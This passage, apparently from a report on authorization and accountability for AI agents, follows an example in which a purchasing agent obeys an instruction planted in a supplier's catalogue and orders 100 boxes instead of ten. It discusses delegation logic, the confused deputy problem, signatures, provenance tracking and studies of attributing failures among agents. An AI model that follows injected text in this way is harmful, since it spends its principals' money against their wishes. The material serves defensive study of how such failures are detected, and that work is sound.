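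The university doesn't have to wait until then. It can timestamp its important old records again now, using a post-quantum signature.

For records that must last decades, the university could add a second signature using SLH-DSA, another US standard, whose security depends on hash functions and not on lattices. Its smallest signatures are 7,856 bytes, compared with 64 bytes for a common elliptic-curve signature. Signatures for each of the 1,048,576 entries would take up about 8.2 GB. If the university signs only the Merkle root, it needs one 7,856-byte signature, plus a 640-byte inclusion proof for each entry.

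## What does a valid chain of signatures prove about who authorised an action?

Suppose the university has kept Ana's signed grant to A, A's signed grant to B, B's signed order for 100 boxes and the certificates for all three keys. An auditor finds that every signature is valid. To conclude that Ana authorised the order, the auditor also needs rules for combining signed statements and several facts that no signature can establish.

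### "Says" and "speaks for"

*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) sets out such rules for a computer network at Digital Equipment Corporation. Its logic has two basic expressions. "X says *s*" means a principal X makes the statement *s*. "X speaks for Y", written X ⇒ Y, means that if X says something, others can believe Y says it too.

Keys are principals in this logic. If a signature on *s* verifies with a public key K, then K says *s*. A person can't make a statement to a program directly, because the words have to arrive through a keyboard, a network or a key. The recipient therefore always has to infer "Ana says *s*".

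Three rules do most of the work:

- *Speaking*: if X ⇒ Y and X says *s*, then Y says *s*.
- *Handoff*: if Y says that X ⇒ Y, then X ⇒ Y. Anyone who already speaks for Y can also do this in Y's name.
- *Chaining*: if X ⇒ Y and Y ⇒ Z, then X ⇒ Z.

The power to speak for someone about everything is broad, so Lampson and colleagues also allow it to be limited to certain statements, such as requests to read one file. Below, "A ⇒ Ana (supplies)" means that A speaks for Ana only about orders for laboratory supplies.

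### The derivation for Ana's order

Assume that both grants cover "supplies" and name no amount, like the plain `purchase` scope in an OAuth token. K(Ana) is Ana's public key, and likewise for the others. The supplier can then reason as follows:

| Line | Statement | How the supplier gets it | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | K(University) speaks for Ana, A and B about which keys are theirs | The supplier trusts the university as an issuer | The issuer is honest and careful |
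| 2 | K(University) says: K(Ana) ⇒ Ana, K(A) ⇒ A, K(B) ⇒ B | The certificates verify | Nobody else has used the issuer's key |
| 3 | K(Ana) ⇒ Ana, K(A) ⇒ A, K(B) ⇒ B | Lines 1 and 2, handoff | The issuer matched each key to the right person or program |
| 4 | K(Ana) says: A ⇒ Ana (supplies) | Ana's grant verifies | Ana signed it, not someone with her key |
| 5 | A ⇒ Ana (supplies) | Lines 3 and 4, handoff | Ana's grant is still in force |
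| 6 | K(A) says: B ⇒ A (supplies) | A's grant verifies | Only A could use A's key |
| 7 | B ⇒ A (supplies) | Lines 3 and 6, handoff | A's grant is still in force |
| 8 | B ⇒ Ana (supplies) | Lines 5 and 7, chaining | "Supplies" means the same in both grants |
| 9 | K(B) says: order 100 boxes for €3,800 | The order's signature verifies | Only B could use B's key |
| 10 | B says: order 100 boxes for €3,800 | Lines 3 and 9, speaking | Nobody has altered B's program |
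| 11 | Ana says: order 100 boxes for €3,800 | Lines 8 and 10, speaking | The order falls within what Ana meant by "supplies" |

The reasoning is valid, but line 11 doesn't show that Ana asked to buy 100 boxes. Lampson and colleagues explain that "X says" means only that "we can proceed as though" X had made the statement, which X may never have seen. They also need every statement to be true or false, so they read a command such as "read this file" as "it would be a good thing to read this file". Line 11 therefore lets the supplier proceed as though Ana had said that buying 100 boxes would be a good thing.

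"Authorised" can mean that Ana gave out authority that covers the order, or that she wanted the order. The derivation supports only the first meaning. The distinction matters for the handoff rule, which Lampson and colleagues justify by arguing that X could instead ask Y to make each statement, with the same effect if Y is competent and available. Here the effect would not be the same, because Ana would have said no if B had asked her to order 100 boxes.

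If Ana's grant had been for "supplies, up to €400 in total", line 11 would not follow, because the order was for €3,800. But the supplier also has a shorter proof that doesn't involve Ana. The university has granted B ⇒ University (orders up to €5,000), which together with line 10 gives "University says: order 100 boxes". The supplier accepted the real order on this basis.

The logic also has a more careful form of delegation that keeps both names visible. If Ana signs a delegation to B and B signs that it accepts, the supplier can conclude that a statement comes from "B for Ana" rather than from Ana alone. B has to accept explicitly because its own authority contributes to the result. Without a delegation, B can only quote Ana, and Lampson and colleagues warn that a principal who quotes another may be mistaken or lying. B made this kind of mistake when it ordered 100 boxes on Ana's behalf.

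### Testing the premises

The last column of the table can be summarised as five premises: nobody stole or shared a key, the issuer matched the keys correctly, nobody altered the program, the grants were in force, and the scope matches what Ana meant. If the auditor gives each premise a 2% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is at most 10%, whether or not the failures are related.

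A shared key weakens the conclusion because, in the logic, it speaks for the whole set of principals that know it. If the glove script has a copy of B's key, line 10 becomes "B or the glove script says: order 100 boxes". The auditor can look for signatures made while B wasn't running, or check whether B kept its key in hardware. Perez, in *Response To "Ten Risks Of PKI"*, recommends smart cards because only one copy of the key then exists, though an intruder may still be able to misuse the key without copying it.

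The premise about the issuer matters most, because a dishonest issuer could certify its own key as Ana's and the other steps of the proof would still hold. To reduce this risk, Lampson and colleagues describe a scheme in which a well-protected, usually offline authority signs a long-lived certificate and an online service countersigns it for a short period. Both signatures are necessary, so an intruder who takes over the online service can delay a revocation but can't certify a false key as Ana's.

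Lampson and colleagues identify the program by a hash of its code, much as SPIRE's selectors do. They add that anyone who relies on a machine to run a program must also trust the machine's report of which program it is running. They can treat a program as a role because running a certain program is much the same as acting in a certain way. This is much less true of B, because the same code and model will order ten boxes after reading one catalogue and 100 after reading another. A correct hash is therefore weaker evidence of how B will act.

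Time is easier to check. A conclusion holds only until the first of its premises expires. If B's certificate runs until 10:30, Ana's grant until 09:50 and A's grant until 09:40, the supplier can rely on line 11 until 09:40. B signed at 09:31, before that deadline. Like an OAuth token, a grant may keep working after its issuer withdraws it, so Lampson and colleagues limited delegations to about 30 minutes.

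### From a sentence to a scope

No certificate or timestamp can show that a scope matches what Ana meant. She made her request in a sentence, but a program needs fields such as a product, a quantity and a maximum price.

The scope will permit some orders that Ana wouldn't accept. With only those three fields, B could buy tips of the wrong size, or tips that arrive in March. The scope will also block some orders that she would accept, such as ten boxes for €410 when the price has gone up. Adding fields rules out more of the unwanted orders, but also more of the wanted ones. For example, if the scope names a brand, B can't buy an equivalent when that brand is out of stock.

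Better translation software would help with part of this. For "reorder", for example, it can look up the size and brand of the previous purchase. But Ana hasn't decided every case in advance, so the software has no complete list to translate. Surapani and colleagues include such "semantic delegation gaps" among the failures specific to agents. A signature can protect her sentence or the fields from later changes, but it can't show that the fields are faithful to the sentence.

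### The confused deputy

Even a perfect scope would leave open who was steering B. Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy*, described the general problem in 1988 with a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers:

1. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file for its debugging output.
2. The compiler also collected usage statistics in a file in the system directory SYSX. To allow this, Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file in SYSX.
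3. The company's billing records were in SYSX too.
4. A customer gave the name of the billing file as the place for the debugging output.
5. The operating system saw that the compiler had permission to write there, and let it overwrite the bills.

The compiler was genuine and had a valid permission. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler having authority from both the customer and Tymshare. It was supposed to use the customer's authority for the debugging output and Tymshare's for the statistics, but had no way to specify to the operating system which one it was using.

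Tymshare added a command for choosing which of the two authorities to use. With it, a request to overwrite the bills using the customer's authority would have failed. But some programs soon needed more than two authorities. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and permit its use. The customer would give the compiler a capability for one output file, and the compiler could write the debugging output only to that file.

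B has the same two sources of authority, Ana's request and the university's standing permission. Prompt injection adds a third party with no authority. Surapani and colleagues describe it as a form of the confused deputy problem in which an agent uses the human user's authority to act on untrusted content from a tool. Tymshare's customer typed the file name where the compiler expected one, whereas the catalogue should have supplied only facts about products. B can treat text in the catalogue as instructions because it has no fixed boundary between facts and instructions.

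Capabilities therefore solve only part of B's problem. If B had held only a capability for Ana's €400 job, the passage could not have led it to buy 100 boxes. But the passage could still have led B to choose a brand at €39.90 a box, and the €399 order would have passed every check.

### What the signature is evidence for

Suppose an auditor has B's order but hasn't yet checked the signature, and considers three explanations. The starting percentages are illustrative.

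| Explanation | Before the check | Chance of a valid signature | After a valid signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider without B's key forged the order | 50% | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| Ana asked for 100 boxes, and B followed her request | 30% | Practically 100% | 60% |
| Ana asked for ten boxes, and B followed the catalogue | 20% | Practically 100% | 40% |

The valid signature all but rules out the outside forger. But B's program signs whatever order the model chooses, so a valid signature is equally likely whether the order came from Ana's request or the catalogue. Ana's request therefore remains one and a half times as likely as the catalogue, as it was before the check. The signature isn't evidence against a thief with a copy of B's key either.

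To decide whether the order for 100 boxes came from Ana or the catalogue, the auditor needs evidence that is more likely under one explanation than the other. Suppose a saved copy of the catalogue page contains an instruction to order by the hundred. The auditor might expect to find such an instruction in 90% of cases where a catalogue had steered the buyer, but in only 1% of cases where the customer had asked for 100 boxes. The odds of 3 to 2 in favour of Ana's request then become 60 to 1 in favour of the catalogue. A signed request for ten boxes would be even stronger evidence against Ana having asked for 100.

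After a prompt injection, the signature and the logs can still identify the software, the operator and, with good records, the running copy and the delegation. But the fact that B acted under Ana's authority no longer shows that B did what Ana asked. Prompt injection also gives people a new excuse. If Ana had ordered 100 boxes and regretted it, she could blame the catalogue, and B's signature would not prove her wrong.

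The delegation records that Mishra and Sharad propose wouldn't settle this either, but they would show what else B read, changed or shared under the same delegation. The university could use them to look for other damage from the same catalogue.

### Does "non-repudiation" claim too much?

Security engineers often say that digital signatures provide non-repudiation, meaning that signers can't later deny what they signed. The idea started from a real advantage that signatures have over shared keys. Schneier on Security's *Risks of PKI* (2000) gives the example of a message that orders a payment of $1,000,000 from Alice to Bob. A code computed from a key they share would convince Bob that Alice sent the message, but it wouldn't convince a judge, because Bob could have computed the code himself. Alice's digital signature avoids this problem because Bob can't make it.

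In *Ten Risks of PKI*, Ellison and Schneier (2000) argue that vendors stretched the term "non-repudiation". In cryptography, it means only that a third party can't forge the signature. Vendors lobbied for laws that made the owner of a certified key responsible for whatever the key signed, even if another person or a virus had used it. Ellison and Schneier contrast this with credit card orders by post or telephone, where a customer can dispute a charge and the merchant has to prove that the customer made the purchase.

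McCullagh and Caelli (2000), in *Non-repudiation in the digital environment*, argue that the technical meaning of non-repudiation conflicts with the legal one. In common-law countries, people can always deny a signature on paper, and whoever relies on it has to prove that it is genuine. Someone who witnessed the signing can help prove this, but the issuer of a certificate isn't present when someone uses the key. McCullagh and Caelli conclude that digital signatures need a trusted computing system on the signer's side that signs only the document the user intends.

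X.509 certificates include a bit, set by the issuer, that was once called "nonRepudiation". Recent editions of the standard call it "contentCommitment", as Docs.rs' *keyusage.rs* notes. Slaw's *The Myth of Non-Repudiation* (2012) lists objections that setting this bit doesn't resolve, such as "I was not using my machine at the time". It also describes a 1995 Utah law that presumed that a person named in an approved certificate intended to be bound by the signature. Critics worried that a grandmother with a weak password could lose her house, and the state later repealed the law.

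Defenders had reasonable replies. A message on an email-security mailing list, *Re: PGP - non-nonrepudiation* (1999), answered that Ellison's arguments apply equally to pen and ink, and that non-repudiation refers to legal proof, not logical proof. Perez accepted the criticism of non-repudiation, but pointed out that every cryptographic system depends on keeping keys secret, and that people use security to reduce risk to an acceptable level, not to remove it. Ed Gerck, whose reply appears in McCullagh (2000), *RE: Non-Repudiation in the Digital Environment*, denied that paper is a gold standard and noted that other evidence, such as a verifiable timestamp, can settle a dispute without a perfectly trusted computer.

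The critics are right about the word "non-repudiation", but a signature can still be useful without being conclusive, as the defenders argue. More careful definitions now reflect both points. According to the internet security glossary that Slaw quotes, a non-repudiation service "does not prevent an entity from repudiating a communication", but provides evidence for resolving the dispute. One of NIST's definitions describes a service that helps determine whether a given entity signed a message. IEEE's *Non-repudiation* calls the service "evidentiary rather than absolute".

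AI agents strengthen the critics' case. *Non-repudiation (was RE: The PAIN mnemonic)* (Wheeler and Wheeler, 2003) quotes a message in which Ellison argued that non-repudiation requires proof that "a particular human being knowingly caused a digital signature to be made". In that debate, a signature made without a person's knowledge usually meant theft or a virus, but B makes such signatures in normal operation. Nobody at the university knew about the order for 100 boxes when B signed it. The comparison with pen and ink is also weaker here, since people who sign on paper at least have the document in front of them.

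### Approving each action

Surapani and colleagues argue that systems should decide whether to authorise each action when an agent calls a tool, rather than rely on broad trust granted at the start. In the strictest version, Ana signs every order herself. Then K(Ana) says "order 100 boxes" and K(Ana) ⇒ Ana, so Ana says "order 100 boxes". The supplier no longer depends on the grants to A and B.

Her approval is also evidence of what she wants, but only if she would probably have refused an unwanted order. Suppose she approves every order she wants, reads a fraction *r* of the requests, and notices a fraction *c* of the unwanted orders she reads. She then approves an unwanted order with probability 1 − *rc*.

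| Share of requests Ana reads | Share of wrong orders she notices when reading | Wrong orders she approves | How much likelier approval is for a wanted order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 14.5% | About 7 times |
| 20% | 95% | 81% | About 1.2 times |
| 0% | Does not apply | 100% | No likelier |

If Ana reads few of the requests, her signature is barely better evidence than B's. She will probably read even less carefully if the agent asks her about everything. The university could ask for approval only when an order differs from the original request, and make Ana type the quantity instead of pressing a button. It could also record what the screen showed and how long she took, since an approval after half a second is poor evidence that she read anything.

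Reading carefully isn't always enough. IEEE mentions malware that changes a document between display and signature, so Ana could see ten boxes and sign for 100. An agent could also split the purchase into ten €380 orders that would each look right. For some actions, such as a long computer command, she may not know enough to recognise a mistake.

### Signing the intent beforehand

Ana could instead sign her request before A starts work, as with the payment mandates that Google proposed. Her signature would add evidence that B's can't provide, because a signed request for ten boxes contradicts an order for 100. If the ordering service compares the request with the order, it can refuse the order before anyone has to pay. Ana would sign only once, however many steps the agents take, and text that B reads later can't change what she signed.

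The weak point is again the translation from words into fields. If A's model fills in the fields and Ana signs without reading them, she may sign for 100 boxes herself. She could also sign her original sentence, so that an auditor could compare it with the fields. But an ordinary program can't enforce a sentence, and a language model that interprets it might also read the supplier's text and follow that instead.

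A vague request such as "Keep the laboratory stocked" gives little protection, because it would cover both ten boxes and 100. Even a precise request could still allow the €399 order from a more expensive brand. The request also has no effect if B can withhold it and use the university's €5,000 permission instead.

### Tracking which text led to which action

Approvals and signed requests are evidence of what Ana wanted. To find out what influenced B, the university has to track B's inputs. Surapani and colleagues distinguish a delegation graph, which records who passed authority to whom, from a provenance graph, which records where content came from and where it can go. They propose consulting both before each action. Both matter here because B may place orders through the supplier's system but shouldn't obey text that comes from it, such as text in the catalogue.

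A simple version labels every piece of text with its source. The order inherits the labels of everything the model had read, and a rule blocks any order with an untrusted label. This would have stopped the order for 100 boxes, but it would also stop every other purchase, because B has to read an untrusted catalogue to find a price.

A finer version of the rule tracks where each field comes from. Ordinary code copies the quantity from Ana's request, so the text on the page can't change ten to 100, but the price may come from the catalogue. This makes the agent less useful. If Ana asks for whichever pack size costs least per tip, the quantity has to depend on the catalogue, and the rule would block a sensible order.

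Labels can also get lost. If B saves a summary of the page in its memory and uses it the next week, the supplier's instruction may look like B's own note unless the software copies the label to the summary. A label also shows only that a passage could have influenced the order. Finding out whether it did takes further tests, such as running the task again without the passage.

For routine purchases, it is probably best to start with a signed request that the ordering service enforces and to ask Ana only about exceptions. Input tracking is more worthwhile when a wrong action is hard to undo or when no simple limit can describe the task.

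### Claims, evidence and what would defeat them

| Claim about the order | Evidence that supports it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has changed the order since someone signed it | A valid signature | A break in the hash function or signature scheme |
| B signed it | B's certificate, a correct registration entry and good protection of the key | A stolen or shared key, or an issuer that certified the wrong program |
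| B was running the approved software | Hardware attestation, with records of the model and instructions | A false report from the machine, or instructions that B loaded after the check |
| The university allowed B to place an order of this size | A permission for up to €5,000, valid at 09:31 | An earlier expiry or withdrawal, or previous spending that used up the limit |
| Ana's grant covered the order | Signed grants from Ana to A and from A to B, with a scope that includes the order | Her €400 limit, an expired grant or a false link in the chain |
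| Ana wanted 100 boxes | Her signed request or approval, showing that quantity | A signed request for ten, a misleading screen or an approval she gave without reading |
| The catalogue passage caused the order | A saved copy of the page, B's inputs and repeated runs with and without the passage | B orders 100 boxes just as often without the passage |

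## Can investigators tell which agent caused a failure?

The university may have good evidence that B placed the order under authority delegated by Ana through A, and still not know how to prevent another such order. The idea of ordering 100 boxes came from the supplier, which isn't in that delegation chain.

Suppose A told B to buy ten boxes but left out Ana's €400 ceiling, and B would have refused to spend €3,800 if it had known about the ceiling. Then A's incomplete handover, the catalogue passage and B's misreading of that passage as an instruction all contributed to the order.

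### Changing one event at a time

In a counterfactual test, an investigator asks whether the order would still have happened if one event had gone differently.

| What goes differently | What B orders |
|---|---|
| A passes on the €400 ceiling | Ten boxes |
| The catalogue page doesn't contain the passage | Ten boxes |
| B reads the passage as a product description | Ten boxes |

Each change would have prevented the order, so the test identifies three causes without ranking them. An engineer can use this result to choose the cheapest repair, but a manager can't use it to determine which agent was at fault.

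The test can also miss real causes when any one of several events would have been enough. Suppose C had also told B in a message that the tips come only in hundreds. If either the message or the catalogue passage were removed, B would still have placed the order because of the other. Neither passes the test, although together they clearly caused the order. An investigator can discover this by removing both at once, but with just ten suspected events there are 1,023 possible combinations to remove.

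Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a measure for such cases in 2004. An event's degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the result depends on this event. The passage and the message each get 1/2, because the investigator has to remove one before the other matters. In the original case, all three events get 1. The degrees add up to 3, so they aren't shares of the blame.

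Because a language model's replies can vary, a single run without the passage proves little. Suppose B orders 100 boxes in 90 of 100 runs with the passage and in two of 100 without it. At most two of those 90 orders would have happened anyway, so the chance that a given order depended on the passage is at least 88/90, or about 98%. If B ordered 100 boxes in 45 of the 100 runs without the passage, this minimum would fall to 50%.

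### Finding the agent and the step

Investigators usually have a log but no time to repeat the task hundreds of times, so researchers have tested whether a language model can find the cause by reading the log. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. Most of the systems came from an algorithm that assembles a team for each task, and one was hand-crafted with five agents. Three experts read the logs and labelled the responsible agent and the step where it went wrong. This took 84 hours in total, and the experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels.

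The labels follow a version of the counterfactual test. An error is "decisive" if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, and if several errors qualify, the earliest one counts. In Ana's case, this rule would attribute the failure to A only because the handover came first. The definition also assumes that the agents act correctly after the corrected step, so an early error can count as decisive even if a later one would have ruined the task anyway.

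GPT-4o then identified the labelled agent in 53.5% of cases when given the whole log at once, and the labelled step in 14.2% when given the log one step at a time. Random guessing identified the agent in 29.1% of the algorithm-generated logs and 12% of the hand-crafted ones.

Results have improved a great deal since then. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026), one agent draws a graph of what each part of the run received and passed on. A second agent follows the graph backwards from the failure and checks each link against the log. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) also works backwards from the final result, using handovers and repeated numbers or phrases to pick out the steps that a model should read closely.

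| Study | Logs | Did the model see the correct answer to the task? | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | All 184 | Average of both settings | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Bakish and colleagues, August 2026 | 125 algorithm-generated | No | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| Bakish and colleagues, August 2026 | 58 hand-crafted | No | 63.8% | 29.3% |
| Luo and colleagues, November 2026, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | All 184 | Yes | 69.6% | 46.2% |
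| Luo and colleagues, November 2026, with GLM-5.3-Flash | 1,140 longer logs from another benchmark, LongRCA | No | 52.3% | 23.6% |

Much of the improvement comes from better models. On the algorithm-generated logs, GPT-4o found the right step in 13.5% of cases when it read the whole log without the answer. Bakish and colleagues got 46.4% from Claude Opus 5 in the same way, before adding their graph. Long logs remain difficult. Luo and colleagues located only 36.2% of the errors in the LongRCA logs, which average 156 steps, even when they accepted answers up to five steps away from the error.

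Accuracy at naming the agent overstates how useful these methods are. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) includes a test in which GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8% of the hand-crafted logs but the right step in only 6.9%. It often blamed the right agent for the wrong step, which is little help to someone trying to repair that agent.

The labels are also open to question. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) cites studies arguing that a single labelled step is often the wrong kind of answer. It also warns that if most labelled errors fall early in the logs, a method can score well by always guessing an early step. *DeFA* (2026) reports that a newer version of the benchmark accepts several answers for some failures. This would suit Ana's case better, but a list of agents would still leave out the catalogue page.

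### Records that connect the agents

An investigator's success also depends on what the agents recorded. *Agent-Canary-Mas* (Liu, Gai and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 975 pairs of tasks in areas such as finance and healthcare. Each pair has one normal run and one in which a legitimate participant misuses something it controls, such as its own description.

In one pair of runs, a coordinating agent has to find out whether a supplier's new bank account has been approved. In both runs, a company called Harbor Supplier Services holds a false record of that approval. In the normal run, Harbor advertises only help with correspondence, so the coordinator asks the proper registry and the payment agent keeps the old account. In the other run, Harbor describes itself as the service for account changes. The coordinator asks Harbor, and the payment agent applies the same rule as before to the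 false record and switches accounts. The two set-ups differ only in Harbor's description, so comparing them is a counterfactual test, but with only one run of each, the different outcomes could also be due to chance.

These pairs show that a suspicious passage in a log may not have caused the failure. With one protocol and one model, misleading content reached the next agent in 97.3% of runs but changed the outcome in only 7.1% of those. The agents usually checked the content or ignored it.

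For the runs that ended in harm, a language model had to name the responsible agents, once from the protocol's own logs and once from records that also linked each choice of agent to the message, the agent that used it and the effect. Liu and colleagues scored the answers with a measure they call Audit-F1, which is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). Precision *P* is the share of named agents that were responsible, and recall *R* is the share of responsible agents that the model named. If C alone was responsible and the model names B and C, *P* is 1/2, *R* is 1 and the score is 67%. If it names only B, the score is zero.

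The study covered 15 cases, one for each combination of three protocols and five kinds of misuse. The misuse concerned an agent's identity, its claimed abilities, the route of a message, the authority given to the message's content, or the reuse of old data. The average score was 29.7% with the protocols' own logs and 95.5% with the linked records.

| Protocol | Own logs | Linked records | What its own logs left out |
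|---|---|---|---|
| Agent2Agent (A2A) | 20.0% | 100.0% | The links from the choice of an agent to the effect of its reply |
| Agent Network Protocol (ANP) | 0.0% | 93.9% | Which agent used a result, and what followed |
| Bot Coordination Service (BCS) | 69.0% | 92.6% | How an agent came to have its role in the task |

Only ANP scored zero, and it did so for all five kinds of misuse. ANP identifies agents with DIDs and authenticates their calls. Its logs record both steps well but don't link a result to the agent that relied on it, so the model could identify which agent had answered a call but not which agent's answer had led to the harm. BCS did much better because all its messages pass through a central coordinator.

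The zero applies to the version and settings of ANP used in this study, and another product could log more. The 95.5% is probably optimistic for real disputes. The researchers designed the linked records, every agent's records were honest, and no agents colluded. The researchers also knew whom to call responsible, because they had planted the misuse. In Ana's case, people would first have to agree on whether A's omission counts.

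### Measuring how much of the chain survives

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues define two measures that an organisation can use before anything goes wrong. Attribution completeness is the share of relevant actions for which the log gives the whole chain from the agent that acted back to the person who started the task. Attribution chain depth is how far, on average, an auditor can trace that chain back from the agent before reaching the first gap.

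Suppose a test of Ana's purchase has four relevant actions:

| Action | True chain | Names in the log | Length recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sends B the job | A, Ana | A, Ana | 2 of 2 |
| B opens the catalogue | B, A, Ana | B, A, Ana | 3 of 3 |
| B's sub-agent compares prices | Sub-agent, B, A, Ana | Sub-agent, B | 2 of 4 |
| B places the order | B, A, Ana | B, Ana | 1 of 3 |

Two of the four chains are complete, so attribution completeness is 50%. Chain depth is (2 + 3 + 2 + 1)/4 = 2, while the true chains average 3 in length. The order counts for only 1 because A is missing and Ana's name comes after the gap. The audit fields that Kasselman and colleagues make mandatory would leave this same gap.

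Depth should be reported with the true chain length, since a system with longer chains can have a higher depth and still lose more names. These measures also require knowing the true chains, so they work best in planned tests.

Even a recovered chain with a perfect score would leave out C, because the chain contains only those who passed on the task. When several components jointly produce a result, Nian and colleagues replace the chain with a network. An arrow from one component to another means that the first's output influenced what the second did. For Ana's order, the arrows run from Ana to A, from A to B and from C to B. An auditor who recovers only the first two has the whole delegation chain but doesn't know where the number 100 came from.

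Investigators can infer some missing details later, but they can't recover a detail that left no trace. Signing a log after a dispute begins also doesn't show that the log was unchanged before it was signed.

### Auditors that repeat what they read

When several companies are involved, an auditor may receive each agent's report on what happened instead of the full logs. *Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) tested what a language model does with such reports. Six agents handled successive stages of a simulated supply chain, from certifying raw materials to receiving goods at a shop. The experiment introduced a defect at one of the first five stages. An agent that noticed a problem could report it and name the stage where it suspected the problem began. A different model then read all the reports and named a stage as the origin.

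The auditing model mostly repeated the agents' suspicions. In the runs where GPT-4.1 Mini played the six agents and none of them had named the true origin, the auditor found it in only 4.1% of cases, while picking one of the five stages at random would find it in 20%. When the same auditor read the original documents, it found the origin in 60.3% of these cases, so the documents contained evidence the model could use.

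Arslan then deleted a single clause from each report, "Suspected origin", along with the stage number, and left everything else in place:

| Had any agent named the true origin? | Auditor's accuracy with the clause | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| No | 4.1% | 45.2% |
| Yes | 70.5% | 55.7% |

Deleting the clause gained about 41.2 percentage points when the agents were wrong and lost about 14.7 when they were right. On these figures, deletion helps on balance if the agents are wrong more than about 26% of the time (14.7/(41.2 + 14.7)). The gain also appeared with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 as auditors, though it ranged from 8.5 to 39 points. In a second simulation, of a software supply chain, the gain was larger and there was no clear loss.

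The auditor was also poor at dismissing false accusations. It accused nobody in 7,996 defect-free runs where no agent raised an alarm. But when an agent raised a false alarm, the auditor named an innocent party in 34.4% of runs with GPT-4.1 Mini agents and 62.6% of runs with Claude Haiku 4.5 agents.

If B reports that A asked for 100 boxes for Ana's order, an auditing model may well accept this, although B's signature doesn't make the statement true. The university should therefore have the auditor examine A's original message before reading any agent's explanation.

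### Asking a narrower question

The answer to "What caused the order?" depends on what the auditor wants to explain. B was buying tips because of Ana's request, but the number 100 came from the catalogue. In *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) give the auditing system a specific question along with the log. Their benchmark has 1,396 questions about which rule an action followed, where a detail came from, how an error spread, or what led to unsafe behaviour.

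Asked where the 100 came from, their method would work roughly like this:

1. It writes an alternative to B's action that leaves out the detail in question, such as ordering tips without settling on 100 boxes.
2. A small language model compares the real action with the alternative. The method calculates how strongly each word in the log affects that comparison.
3. It gives more weight to words related to the question, then ranks the steps in the log.
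4. Two other small models repeat the process. If all three rank the same step first, the method accepts it. Otherwise, another language model chooses from their highest-ranked steps.

The method found the correct source in 64.5% of cases, compared with 60.4% for the best frontier model in the test. It doesn't need access to the model that acted, which is useful when another company hosts B's model. But it traces only what is visible in the log. If it identifies the catalogue page as the source, the auditor has a good candidate for the counterfactual test but no proof of what happened inside B's model.

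### Tracing agents from the text alone

Sometimes the logs are gone and only a report or email remains. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes hiding a statistical mark in each agent's writing. Each agent has its own secret key, which its software uses to make certain words slightly more likely as the model writes.

In a simplified version, the key and the preceding words divide the vocabulary into a favoured half and an ordinary half. A 100-word passage written without this key would contain about 50 favoured words. A count of 65 is three standard deviations above that average, and chance would produce a count at least that high in fewer than one in 500 passages. An auditor who holds every agent's key slides a window along the text and scores the words inside it against each key. Where the highest score switches from A's key to B's, the author has probably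 changed.

In tests with four to six agents, the full method assigned 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent. Marking the text had no significant effect on the models' accuracy in arithmetic and school mathematics. When the researchers removed all agent names from the failure logs that Zhang and colleagues had collected, the marks raised the share of cases in which a model identified the agent responsible from 0–4.2% to 21.5–24.5%, which is still far too low to settle a dispute.

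The method works only if the agents' operators add the marks beforehand and give the auditor the keys. Heavy rewriting weakens the marks, and the study doesn't cover people who deliberately remove or forge them. Anyone with B's key could presumably write text that seems to come from B. The method would also work poorly on the order for 100 boxes, because a form with a product, a quantity and a price contains too few freely chosen words. If B repeated the supplier's advice in an email to Ana, the words would carry B's mark even though the advice came from C.

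### What identity adds to the investigation

Reliable identities help the university gather the right evidence. It can use B's identifier, copy number and delegation number to find the log entries for Ana's job, whereas an ordinary log can leave it unclear whose job it was. C's certificate shows which supplier to ask for records. Valid signatures let the university set aside forgery by outsiders and focus on what the real agents did.

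To find the cause, the university also needs the catalogue page as B saw it, A's message to B, B's instructions and settings, and the version of the model. With these, it can repeat the purchase using a dummy ordering service that buys nothing. Suppose it runs each of four combinations 50 times and counts the orders for 100 boxes. The results here are invented:

| | With the passage | Without the passage |
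|---|---|---|
| A leaves out the €400 ceiling | 45 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| A passes on the ceiling | 2 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

These results would show that the order depended on both the passage and the missing ceiling, and that correcting either would prevent nearly all such orders. The university could test B's part by repeating the runs with different instructions or another model. If the company that hosts B's model has withdrawn the version that placed the order, the university can't repeat the runs faithfully. It then has to rely much more on reading the log, and the best current methods for doing that still often pick the wrong step.

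## Does tracing an action settle who is legally responsible?

Suppose the university has shown that the catalogue passage caused the order, but the supplier still wants its €3,800. A court would ask what each side agreed to, what each could reasonably believe about the other, and who should bear the loss. A verifier can't settle these questions, because it only applies a fixed check to some data and gets the same answer whoever runs it.

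*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) lists six things the law has to settle for every act of an agent, and calls the lack of quick and reliable answers the "legal attribution gap".

| Question | What the records show about Ana's order | What a court may still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| For whom does the agent act? | B's credential names the university | Usually nothing |
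| With what authority? | The university allowed €5,000, and Ana allowed €400 | Which limit counts against the supplier |
| Does that person have legal capacity? | Nothing | Rarely in doubt for a university, but a child may not be able to make the same contract |
| What rights and duties follow? | The product, quantity and price | The other terms, such as returns |
| Can anyone enforce them? | Nothing | Which country's law and courts apply |
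| Who is liable for the loss, and for how much? | The page that B read, and the test results | Mistake, deception and carelessness |

### Does the order bind the university?

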